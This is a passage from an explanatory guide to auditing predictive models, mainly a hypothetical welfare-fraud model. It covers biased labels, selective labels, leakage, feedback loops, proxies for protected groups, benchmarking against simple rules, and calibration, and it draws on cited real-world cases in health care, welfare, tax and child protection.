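| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Even the last model fell well short of 46.5%, probably because it predicted illness from the previous year's insurance claims, while the swaps used illness that doctors had recorded.

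The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health and cost, with the same inputs and training method, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. Review by doctors had corrected much less of the problem, as Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled after review, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

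An auditor can use the same method elsewhere by finding a second measure closer to the system's stated purpose and comparing groups on it at equal scores. At the benefits agency, the label "wrongful" covers both fraud and honest mistakes. If the agency says its purpose is to catch fraud, the auditor could have specialists sort a few hundred wrongful claims into the two kinds. Claimants with irregular working hours probably make more mistakes about their income, so a smaller share of them may be committing fraud than of other claimants with the same score. Finding a better measure is hard, because most auditors will have nothing as good as the diagnoses and blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues had.

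### Labels that record someone's judgement

The label "wrongful" in the agency's records is an investigator's judgment, unlike a blood test result, which measures something about the patient. Suppose investigators treat an honest mistake as wrongful 40% of the time for minority claimants and 20% for everyone else. If the model's inputs let it distinguish the two groups, it learns to give higher scores to honest mistakes by minority claimants. Flagging one counts as a success on the held-out data if an investigator labelled it "wrongful", so the investigators' unfairness makes the model look more accurate.

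Amsterdam used labels of this kind to train a model that screened welfare applications for investigation. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, says the labels came from past investigations and that the city admitted they were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city claimed in a public register that the model could judge which applications deserved investigation better than staff could. Because staff had supplied the labels, the model's agreement with them could not show this. In a 2023 pilot, the model mostly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the chance that one would find a problem, and the city shelved it. Lighthouse Reports found the decline in performance hard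 to attribute, and part of it came from a threshold that was too low, so the labels are only one possible cause.

A more recent example is the model that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. DWP trained it on past claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, counts a referral as correct if staff then refused payment. The model referred some age groups more often than the comparison group, even though staff refused a smaller share of those referrals. DWP concluded that the model needed retraining. The assessment doesn't show that bad labels caused the problem, but it couldn't have revealed bad labels either, because if staff wrongly refused honest people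 from one group, it would count those referrals as correct.

DWP does prevent the model from influencing the labels directly. Staff don't see the score or know that the model made the referral, and they receive cases from a control group as well. Without these precautions, a flag could make an investigator more suspicious and so lead to a finding that appears to confirm the flag.

To measure how much labels depend on who assigned them, an auditor can have two investigators independently judge 200 old files, with names and earlier verdicts removed. Suppose each calls 20% of the files wrongful and they agree on 85%. By chance alone they would agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

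(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

This is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which would be a poor basis for decisions about people's income. Even a high kappa would not show that the labels are correct, because two investigators can share a prejudice. The auditor should also check how often claimants overturned a finding on appeal, whether this differed between groups, and whether anyone corrected the label afterwards.

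The question labellers answer also matters. A clerk might record whether the declared income differs from the tax record, which is a fact, but the label "wrongful" is a judgement that the claimant broke a rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* identifies a few systems whose developers used factual labels even though the systems were meant to support judgements. If the agency did this, every innocent discrepancy would count as an offence.

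### Outcomes known only for selected people

Suppose the agency received 200,000 claims over the years its records cover. Investigators checked 20,000 of them, which make up the records, and found 2,000 wrongful. Nobody knows how many of the other 180,000 were wrongful, a gap that researchers call the selective labels problem. From the records alone, the wrongful share of all claims could be anything from 1% to 91%.

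If the true share is 2%, another 2,000 wrongful claims went unnoticed. Perhaps investigators mostly picked files in which the declared income looked odd, while most of the claims they missed involved an undeclared partner. A model trained on the investigated files learns to detect odd incomes. If it detects 60% of the kind of wrongful claim that investigators found and 20% of the kind they missed, its detection rate across all wrongful claims is 40%. The held-out data come from the same investigated files, so testing on them still gives a rate of 60%.

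*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether a model was right to refuse someone a loan officer had accepted, but there were no records for people the model would accept and the officer had refused. An evaluator can therefore only calculate a range for the model's performance, from the result if all those people would have defaulted to the result if all would have repaid.

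Statistical repairs can narrow the range, but they need assumptions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes one repair, which fills in the missing outcomes with predictions based on the known ones. This works if refused applicants would have behaved like accepted applicants with the same recorded inputs. It can fail if the loan officer noticed something unrecorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this complication. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), such methods also commonly assume that every person had some chance of being selected.

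*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes a more cautious method, which assumes a limit on how much selected and unselected cases differ. If the agency assumes that unchecked claims are wrongful no more often than checked ones, the range shrinks from 1–91% to 1–10%, which is still a tenfold uncertainty.

The gap makes models worse as well as harder to test. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports simulations with the same gap as a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff learn the outcome only for calls they decide to follow up. The researchers knew every simulated outcome, and every method that learned from outcomes did worse when it was trained on only the selected ones. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), DWP is testing a new model to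 choose existing claims for review. If its labels come only from claims that staff chose to review, the test data will have the same gap.

### Following up a random sample

The surest way to learn about unselected cases is to check some of them at random. Of the 10,000 new claims in the precision example, the model flags 1,100 and leaves 8,900, of which 80 are wrongful. Suppose investigators check 500 of the unflagged claims and find five wrongful. The 95% Wilson interval for the wrongful share runs from 0.4% to 2.3%, or 38 to 206 missed claims. With the 120 wrongful claims found among those the model flagged, this puts the model's detection rate between about 37% and 76%. Checking 2,000 unflagged claims and finding 20 wrongful would narrow the range to between 47% and 68%, but would take almost twice as many checks as the 1,100 claims the model flags.

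Uneven sampling is cheaper. The agency could check 20% of the unflagged claims that score above 0.2, where most of the missed wrongful claims probably are, and 2% of the rest. Each checked claim would then count as five in the calculation if it came from the higher-scoring group and fifty if it came from the lower. The weakness is that a single wrongful claim found in the lower group adds fifty to the estimate.

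The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits tax returns it finds suspicious and also examines a random sample of returns almost line by line. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used nearly 72,000 of these random checks to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. The 780,000 tax audits in their data would not have been enough on their own, because nearly all of them covered returns the IRS had targeted.

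Such checks can be expensive. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) cite figures that put the average cost of a tax audit at $6,418 face to face and $564 by post. At those prices, 500 checks would cost about $3.2 million face to face or $282,000 by post.

Random checks also burden the people checked. In the agency's sample, 495 of the 500 claimants did nothing wrong, and nobody had a reason to suspect them. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes a low earner's refund during a tax audit, and that tax audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for. The agency could reduce the harm by paying on time and checking afterwards, and by consulting records it already holds before contacting anyone. It also has to decide beforehand what happens if a random check finds a wrongful claim. When Amsterdam had experts re-examine applications its model had flagged, the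 results had no consequences for the applicants. This approach protects people but means ignoring some overpayments.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani and Bana, 2026) analysed 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's models. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana recommends that employers occasionally advance a small random sample of the candidates their tool would reject, and track how they perform. If they do as well as the candidates the tool selected, it is rejecting good applicants. Random selection benefits the candidates who are advanced, but a lender would find it harder to justify, because a randomly approved borrower who can't repay ends up in debt.

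### When the model's decisions become its training data

Once the agency uses version 3 of its model, the scores determine which claims investigators see, and the findings become training data for version 4. Training on these findings can correct scores that are too high, because investigators check those claims and find nothing wrong, but scores that are too low tend to persist because nobody investigates those claims. Suppose 5% of claims from self-employed people are wrongful, but the old records include only 20 claims from this group. There is a 36% chance that none of those 20 was wrongful, and the model could then give self-employed claimants low scores for years.

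The loop is worse if the agency counts uninvestigated claims as correct. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims, 2% of them wrongful. Investigators check 600 random claims in the first district and 400 in the second, and find 12 and 8 wrongful. The first district appears to have 50% more wrongful claims. If the agency responds by checking 800 claims there and 200 in the second, it will find about 16 and 4, and the first district will appear to have four times as many wrongful claims.

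Decisions can also change the outcomes. Extra care may keep a high-scoring patient well, and a later model trained on that patient's record would learn to rate similar patients as low risk. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind before they used patients' health to judge the scores.

To test for feedback, an auditor needs to know how each case entered the training data, whether through the model, a tip-off, an investigator's choice or random selection. The auditor can then refit the model without the cases that an earlier version selected and see whose scores change. Random checks allow a more direct test because the auditor can compare the predicted and actual shares of wrongful claims among low scorers. DWP's control group could be used for this when the department retrains its model. The model's referrals led to about 7,000 refusals in three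 years (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*), but all of those requests had scored as high risk.

### Why deleting the group variable is not enough

Organisations often remove race or sex from a model's inputs to prevent bias, but disparities can remain. The health-care model had no race variable, and the IRS does not record taxpayers' race, but Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the IRS selects Black taxpayers for tax audits at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They give a range because they had to infer race from names and neighbourhoods, which is imperfect.

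Other inputs can carry the same information. Suppose 60% of the agency's minority claimants live in one district, but only 3% of other claimants do. About 63% of the district's claimants are then from the minority, so a model that gives the district higher scores will mostly affect minority claimants. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model had 315 inputs, including language skills. Amsterdam's had only 15, and none explicitly recorded gender or racial background, but its designers knew that some might act as stand-ins for them.

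An auditor can fit a second model to predict group membership from the decision model's inputs. An AUC close to 0.5 suggests that the inputs contain little information about the group, while 0.9 would mean that deleting the group variable has removed almost none of that information. A high AUC shows that the information is available, but not that the decision model uses it. To check whether it does, the auditor can refit the decision model without the suspect inputs and see whether the gap between the groups' scores shrinks. Both tests need data on group membership, so the agency should keep the group variable for auditing even if the decision model doesn't use it.

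Removing every stand-in is rarely practical, because an input such as household size may be related to ethnicity and also affect what a family is entitled to. Adding inputs can also do harm when the labels are faulty, because an input can help predict the fault. If investigators were stricter in one district, adding the district would improve the model's match with the labels but make it worse at identifying wrongful claims. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that a fitting program will ignore unhelpful inputs.

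### Should an audit question the objective?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits should examine a system's purpose as well as its performance. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who benefits and who suffers from its errors, and how people can contest a decision. Otherwise, they warn, an audit "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". O’Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, similarly argues that the threat to marginalised communities is that these systems will work exactly as designed.

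Audit criteria have to be checkable, and auditors cannot test whether a government should pursue benefit fraud harder than tax evasion. Many auditors also have no authority over such choices. Galdon Clavell notes that an inspection by a data-protection authority is limited to data-protection law. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) takes savings as the goal and recommends that departments adjust their algorithms to maximise them, though it also calls for public bodies to report the effects on different groups of customers. The office wrote that report under the National Audit Act 1983, which does not entitle it to question the merits of a department's policy objectives.

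Auditors can still examine the choice of label without choosing the objective themselves. They can check whether the organisation recorded its reasons for the choice, and Galdon Clavell's checklist already covers whether the organisation compared the system with other options. They can also test the label against the organisation's stated purpose. The health-care model failed that test because its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but its label was cost.

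The IRS case is harder, because the label and the stated purpose match. The agency says its main programme for checking people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners, looks for overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues found in simulations that this objective selected Black claimants at higher rates than others, while an objective of finding the most underreported tax of any kind selected them at lower rates. The second objective would also uncover more unpaid tax, but the average tax audit would cost more, because more audits would have to examine business income. An auditor of the system can report these results to the IRS and Congress and leave the choice of objective to them.

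## Has the model learned patterns that hold for new cases?

Even if the benefits agency's labels are sound and its records cover every group, its model could still have learned patterns that are true only of the 16,000 claims in the training data. This is called overfitting. For example, perhaps 11 of those claims arrived on a 29 February and four of them, by coincidence, were wrongful. A flexible fitting program will give leap-day claims higher scores because this brings the scores closer to the labels, but the adjustment won't make scores more accurate for claims on the next leap day.

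A model that has learned peculiarities of its training data usually performs better on that data than on held-out data. The agency's developers report an AUC of 0.95 on the training claims and 0.88 on the 4,000 held-out claims, so the model did learn some peculiarities.

Nearly every model scores higher in training than on held-out data, and the size of that gap is a poor basis for judging the model. A cruder model might score 0.76 in training and 0.75 on held-out claims, yet be worse at ranking new claims than a model with a much larger gap.

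Large models can also fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a neural network on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. It classified all the training photographs correctly, and between 86% and 89% of new ones, depending on the training settings. They then gave the photographs random labels and trained the network again. It still matched every training label, but classified only about 10% of new photographs correctly, no better than guessing. A model with a perfect training score may therefore be good or worthless, so an auditor has to judge it by its score on held-out data.

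### A field that investigators fill in later

The held-out score can be wrong too. One input to the agency's model is the date the agency wrote to the claimant's employer. Investigators send this letter after they open a file, mostly when something looks odd. In the held-out data, they had sent it for 300 of the 400 wrongful claims (75%) and 540 of the 3,600 correct ones (15%). The model learned to associate the letter with wrongful claims, but this pattern can't help it assess a new claim, because nobody has written to the employer when the claim arrives.

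The auditor deletes the field, refits the model in the same way, and gets an AUC of 0.74 on the same held-out claims, down from 0.88. This drop is twice the gap between training and held-out performance. Comparing those two results didn't reveal the problem because the letters were in both sets of records. The drop is too large to be due to chance, since 400 wrongful claims are enough to estimate an AUC of 0.74 to within about 0.03. If the agency sets the threshold so that the refitted model still flags 10% of correct claims, the model catches about 140 of the 400 wrongful ones, down from 240.

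The version already in use could do even worse. It treats a missing letter as a sign of innocence, so it scores every new claim too low and fewer claims reach the 0.3 threshold.

This is an example of leakage, in which the model receives information in training or testing that it would not have when making a real decision. An auditor can look for leakage by asking who fills in each input and when. The auditor can also compare the records with new claims. The letter date is present in 21% of the held-out records but in none of the claims when the model scores them. Another check is to test how well each field predicts the label on its own. The letter date alone has an AUC of 0.80, higher than that of all the other inputs combined. None of these checks requires refitting the model, but measuring the effect of the leakage does.

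Medical researchers make the same mistake with billing codes, which hospitals finalise only after a patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, used only these codes to "predict" in-hospital deaths in a public database of 422,534 admissions. Their three models reached AUCs of about 0.97. Brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care were among the most predictive codes. One model also relied on codes for superficial corneal injuries, possibly because staff record such minor problems mainly when a patient is fairly stable.

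They then examined 92 often-cited studies that had used this database or its predecessor to predict something about a hospital stay. Of these, 37 used codes from the same stay, even though the documentation of both databases warns against it.

Dates in the records can also mislead an auditor. Hospitals mark some conditions as "present on admission", but add this mark after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying on the time when the system stored each entry. An auditor at the agency should do the same, because an investigator might enter a letter's date weeks after sending it, or fill in several fields at once when closing the file.

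Sometimes the inputs contain the label itself. Public data sets for autism screening derive the label from a questionnaire score, and many models receive the questionnaire answers as inputs. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) points out that such a model only reconstructs the scoring rule. Free text can also reveal the label. *Note2Narr* (2026) checked records about 224 students and found no label codes, and no student appeared in both the training and test data. But 14 records mentioned the student's true condition and its severity close together, and 47 contained phrases such as "diagnosed with". The researchers then masked these cues to see how much the predictions depended on them. The agency would need a similar search if its model used caseworkers' notes as input.

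### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types of leakage. At the benefits agency they might look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | The developers report the training AUC of 0.95 |
| Preparing all the data together | They copy rare records several times before the split, so copies land on both sides |
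| Choosing inputs with all the data | They keep the 50 inputs that best predict the label in all 20,000 records, then split |
| Duplicates | A clerk entered one claim twice, and each set gets a copy |
| Illegitimate inputs | The letter to the employer |
| Wrong order in time | They train on recent claims and test on older ones |
| Related cases | A couple's two claims fall on opposite sides of the split |
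| Biased choice of test cases | They leave out the borderline claims, which are the hardest to judge |

Unlike earlier writers, Kapoor and Narayanan count a biased choice of test cases as leakage because it also makes a model look better than it is.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed this list from a survey of reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. They found 22 such reviews from 17 fields, and all 22 reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. A fully systematic search was impossible because fields use different names for the same mistakes. They regard 294 as a lower bound, since most reviewers had read the papers without checking the code. However, that number can't be turned into an error rate, because some reviews covered only papers already known to have problems.

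Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews covering 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. The largest entry was for law, where one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predicted civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models did much better than an older statistical method. All four had leakage, and correcting it removed the complex models' advantage. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, according to the Princeton page. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions that requires researchers to argue that each type of leakage is absent. An auditor could ask a developer for one, but would still have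 to run the code to verify the answers.

### The same people on both sides of the split

Leakage has also affected the reported performance of a model that a government was using. Since August 2016, staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a model to help decide which reports to investigate. Its developers tested it on a random 30% of the records and reported an AUC of about 0.77 to 0.78.

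Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, disclosed two mistakes in that test. A call about three siblings created three records, and the split could put some in the training data and others in the test data. The model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, and siblings often have the same outcome, so one child's record was strong evidence of the others' outcomes. The developers had also used all the data, before splitting it, to choose 71 inputs from more than 800. A version of the model built without these mistakes had an AUC of 0.74. Chouldechova and colleagues write that finding the mistakes earlier would not have changed whether or how the county used the model.

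The published accounts disagree about whether any child appeared in both the training and test data. Chouldechova and colleagues say that some did, in different referrals. The county's report, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that only siblings were split between the two sets. An auditor with the children's identifiers could have settled this by counting the children who appeared in both. For the next version, the developers put all the children on a referral in the same set.

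To check the agency's split, an auditor would match people across the training and held-out sets by identity number, address and bank account, then recalculate the AUC without the held-out claims with a match. The difference may be small. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (2026), 18 of 217 test notes came from patients who also had notes in the training data. Removing them changed the AUCs of nine models by between −0.001 and +0.016, so the overlap had not inflated the results.

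Some overlap between the people in the training and test data can be realistic, because the model will score new claims from people who have claimed before. In that case the auditor should split the records by date, so that the model learns only from a person's earlier claims.

### Inputs that reflect what staff already suspect

An input can be available when a model makes a prediction and still make the model look more useful than it is. Many US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scores each patient every 20 minutes, using medical records that include the tests and treatments doctors have ordered. A doctor who orders a blood culture probably already suspects an infection.

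*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.87 using all scores up to discharge, and 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Also excluding scores from after the first sign that staff were testing for or treating sepsis lowered the AUC to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model had less data early in a stay, which may explain some of the last drop. This comparison required stored scores and timestamps, but no access to the training data and no refitting.

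Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that auditors should treat a model's reliance on clinical judgment separately from leakage. The order for a blood culture was already in the record when the model ran, so checking dates would not reveal a problem. Relying on that order is a flaw if the model is supposed to help before staff suspect a problem. They also report that an updated version of the Epic model did much better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 falling only to 0.80 to 0.90 when the test stopped at the first relevant order. A finding about one version may therefore be wrong for the next.

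The agency might have the same problem with tip-offs. If a neighbour reports a claimant before the model runs, the report is a legitimate input. But investigators would probably investigate that claim even without the model, so the auditor should also calculate the AUC for claims without a tip-off.

### Testing the model step by step

An auditor with full access can start by rerunning the developers' code for cleaning, splitting, fitting and scoring on the raw records, and checking that the result is again about 0.88. Small differences are normal if the fitting program uses random numbers. Getting the same figure doesn't show that it's right, because the letters to employers are still in the data. The rerun is useful mainly because the auditor sees the order of the steps, such as whether the developers chose the inputs before they split the records.

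The next test uses a held-out set that the developers have never seen. The agency freezes the model, and the auditor collects claims that investigators have decided since then. A thousand such claims, 100 of them wrongful, would give the AUC to within about 0.06. The auditor needs the inputs as they were when each claim arrived, because a copy of the database made today would include the letters. If the system stored its scores at the time, the auditor can use those. A bad result could also mean that claimants or rules have changed, and comparing different periods would help to show whether they have.

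Cross-validation shows whether a result depends on one lucky split of the data. The auditor divides the 16,000 training records into ten parts of 1,600, fits a model on nine parts, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing once. The average score estimates how well the fitting method works, and the spread shows how much the scores depend on which records are used. Since this produces ten new models, it doesn't directly test version 3. Lones (2021) warns in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* against picking the model with the best result and reporting that result as its performance, because that model may just have had the easiest test cases.

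Developers also use cross-validation to choose settings, such as how complex the model may be. If they try 20 settings and report the best average, the figure will be somewhat flattering, because some of the winner's lead is luck. Nested cross-validation avoids this:

1. Divide the records into five parts and set one aside.
2. Run a separate five-part cross-validation on the other four, and choose the best of the 20 settings.
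3. Fit a model with that setting on all four parts, and test it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each of the five parts has been set aside once.

This requires fitting the model 505 times, which is easy for a small model but may take too much computation for a large neural network. Any selection of inputs must be repeated in each round, using only that round's training records.

The auditor can use a shuffled-label test to check for mistakes in the procedure. The auditor randomly reassigns the labels "wrongful" and "correct" among all 20,000 records, then repeats every step, including the choice of inputs. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the inputs, so the AUC on held-out claims should be close to 0.5. With 400 wrongful claims, about 95% of these runs should give an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53. If the results are consistently around 0.6, information about the held-out labels is getting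 into the fitting. To catch duplicates, the auditor has to give both copies of a claim the same shuffled label.

*Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (2026) describes a shuffled-label test on models that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients. The AUC fell to about 0.55, which the researchers took as evidence against leakage in the evaluation. Whether 0.55 is close enough to chance depends on the number of patients and runs. The test cannot detect an illegitimate input, because shuffling also breaks the link between that input and the label, so the agency's model would pass it with the employer letters included. The researchers also refitted their models without the breathing-support input, which they thought might dominate the predictions. This kind of test could have exposed the letters.

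A learning curve plots performance against the number of training records. The auditor has already used one for the minority group. Suppose that for the whole training set, without the letters, the training AUC falls from 0.98 with 2,000 records to 0.90 with 16,000, while the held-out AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.74. The curves are still converging, so more records would probably improve the model. A very high held-out AUC with only a few hundred records can be a sign of leakage, because a model needs few examples to learn from a field that nearly reveals the outcome.

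The tests need different kinds of access, and most would miss the employer letters:

| Test | What the auditor needs | Would it expose the letters? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the evaluation | Raw records, code, ability to refit | Not from the result alone |
| Fresh held-out claims | The model or its stored scores, and new labelled claims | Yes, with inputs as they were on arrival |
| Cross-validation, simple or nested | Training data, ability to refit | No |
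| Shuffled labels | Training data, code, ability to refit | No |
| Learning curve | Training data, ability to refit | It might give a hint |
| Matching people across the split | Identifiers for both sets | No |
| Checking when each input becomes available | Records with storage times, and staff who know the process | Yes |
| Refitting without a suspect input | Training data, ability to refit | Yes, and it measures the effect |

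An auditor who cannot refit the model should therefore ask for fresh cases and storage times first.

### Using the same test data repeatedly

Held-out data lose their value as a test if developers use them repeatedly. Suppose the agency's developers build 20 models that all have a true AUC of 0.74, and choose the one that does best on the 4,000 held-out claims. If the models' chance errors were unrelated, the chosen model would score about 0.77. The best score on the minority group's 80 held-out claims, only eight of which are wrongful, would be about 0.9. Models fitted to the same records tend to make similar errors, so scores are usually inflated by less than this, but the inflation is worst for small groups.

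Developers should compare candidate models on separate validation data and use the test data once, at the end. An auditor can ask for a log of every time anyone scored a model on the test data. Without one, the auditor should assume the reported result overstates the model's performance and rely on results from new cases instead.

Research communities also share test sets, so thousands of teams may tune their models to the same one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, investigated this by re-creating the test sets of two widely used image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for one collection and 11 to 14 for the other. But models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, so improvements on the old test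 had carried over. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that repeated use of the old ones was not the main cause of the drop.

This is only partly reassuring for the agency. The image collections had 10,000 and 50,000 test images, so chance affected the results much less than it would with 400 wrongful claims. The study also shows that accuracy can fall by ten percentage points on a new test set that was meant to be equivalent.

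### Language models that may have seen the test cases

A similar problem arises if the agency replaces its model with a system built on a commercial language model. The agency may have kept its test cases away from its own developers, but it doesn't know what data the language model's maker used for training. If the test cases were ever public, the model may have learned the answers.

Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, examined this for Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about 4 million tables to make predictions from rows of data. Its makers had acknowledged that up to a third of the tables used to test it might also be in its training data, but expected this to have little effect. Gorla and Puduppully searched the training data for test cases from the data sets on which the model did best. One of these, on women's employment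 in the US, overlapped completely with the training data, and the model's accuracy on it was 99.6%.

The usual search for duplicate rows can miss such overlaps, because the same records may appear elsewhere under different column names. In some tasks, the training data can contain the answer without containing the record itself. For example, if the model has to predict the day of the week from a date, any table that lists dates with their weekdays will supply the answer. Gorla and Puduppully could check this only because Tabula-8B's makers had published its training data, and auditors of commercial models will rarely have such access.

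*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that an auditor can run just by questioning the model. The auditor hides about a fifth of the values in a real row and asks the model to choose the right ones from five options, or shows it five rows and asks which is real. A model that has never seen the data and has no other clues should be right about 20% of the time. The auditor then repeats the questions with altered versions of the data. In one version, the auditor replaces the column names and categories with codes to see whether the model was relying on the meaning of the words. In another, the auditor redraws the values in each column separately, which keeps the column's typical values but destroys the real combinations.

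Silvestri and colleagues tried this with seven language models and eight well-known public data sets, and found evidence of contamination in four of the data sets. Older tests, which ask a model to reproduce rows word for word, were much less sensitive. On a widely used set of US census records, all six models tested that way got 0 out of 250 rows right. Silvestri and colleagues say their own findings contradict that result.

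Their threshold is low, though, because they treat any result significantly better than random guessing as a sign of contamination. A model might beat random guessing by using general knowledge, for example that people with degrees tend to earn more. Silvestri and colleagues therefore regard the evidence as stronger when a model also beats a method that guesses from how common each value is. Even then, the test shows that the model knows something about the data, but not how much this inflated its accuracy. For an estimate, Gorla and Puduppully cite a 2024 study by Bordt and colleagues. It found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised several public data sets and lost about six percentage points of accuracy when the researchers altered the data to disrupt recall.

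The agency's claims are confidential, so they are less likely than census tables to be in a language model's training data. The auditor should still prefer claims decided after the model's training ended, and find out whether the vendor keeps the questions it receives. If the vendor may train on them, the audit could put the test cases into the next version's training data, and the agency would need new cases to test that version.

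## Is the model better than the alternatives?

Without the letters to employers, the agency's model has an AUC of 0.74. The agency can't decide from that figure alone whether to use the model. If a rule that fits on an index card reaches 0.72, the model adds little, but if the current way of picking claims is close to chance, even 0.65 would be an improvement. Benchmarking means comparing a model with its alternatives on the same cases. The alternatives worth testing are a simple rule or small statistical model, the people or process now making the decision, and other models of similar accuracy.

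### A rule with three variables

Suppose the auditor writes a rule that adds points to a claim for a recent change in declared income, each adult in the household, and each year since the agency last checked the claimant. On the 4,000 held-out claims, of which 400 are wrongful, the rule has an AUC of 0.72.

For a fair comparison, the rule and the model must use only what the agency knows when a claim arrives. The rule would have looked very poor next to the 0.88 that the developers first reported, which depended on the letters. The auditor also has to set the rule's points using only the training claims, or the rule gets an unfair advantage. Developers are more likely to favor their own model, by tuning it for weeks and comparing it with a rule that nobody tried to improve.

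Each AUC is uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction, so a difference of 0.02 may look like noise. But both figures come from the same claims. If the sample happens to contain many easy claims, both are too high, and much of the error cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other. A paired bootstrap takes advantage of this:

1. Draw 400 claims at random from the 400 wrongful ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Draw 3,600 from the correct claims in the same way.
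2. Calculate the AUC of the model and of the rule on these claims, and subtract.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the differences.
4. Take the 50th lowest and the 50th highest as the ends of a 95% interval.

If the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.038, the model is probably better at ranking claims, but its advantage could be close to zero. If the auditor had drawn different claims for the model and the rule, the interval would have been about −0.02 to 0.06, which doesn't show which is better. When some households have several claims, the auditor should draw whole households. The method treats the model and the rule as fixed, so it doesn't show whether the model would still be better after retraining.

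The AUC covers every possible threshold, but the agency has a fixed number of investigators. The results might look like this if it could investigate only the highest-scoring of the 4,000 claims:

| Claims investigated | Wrongful claims found by the model | Found by the rule | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 74 | 80 | 20 |
| 500 | 142 | 128 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 220 | 207 | 100 |

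With 500 investigations, the model finds 14 more wrongful claims than the rule and sends 14 fewer honest people to an investigator. With 200, the rule does better despite its lower AUC.

This comparison is simple because both methods select the same number of claims. When the numbers differ, one method may miss fewer wrongful claims but flag more honest claimants. The auditor then has to state how many needless investigations are as bad as one missed claim. An agency might also accept slightly worse results from the rule because staff can explain it to a claimant.

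### Do the scores match real frequencies?

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of claims scoring around 0.3 should be wrongful. To check this, the auditor groups the held-out claims into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of claims in that band that are wrongful.

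The agency's model could pass this check on held-out claims and still be badly calibrated for new ones, because 10% of held-out claims are wrongful but perhaps only 2% of new claims are. If wrongful claims have the same characteristics in both sets, and so do correct claims, the auditor can correct a score by multiplying its odds by (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90), or about 0.18. For example, a score of 0.3 is equivalent to odds of 0.43. The correction reduces these odds to 0.079, which is a 7% chance that the claim is wrongful.

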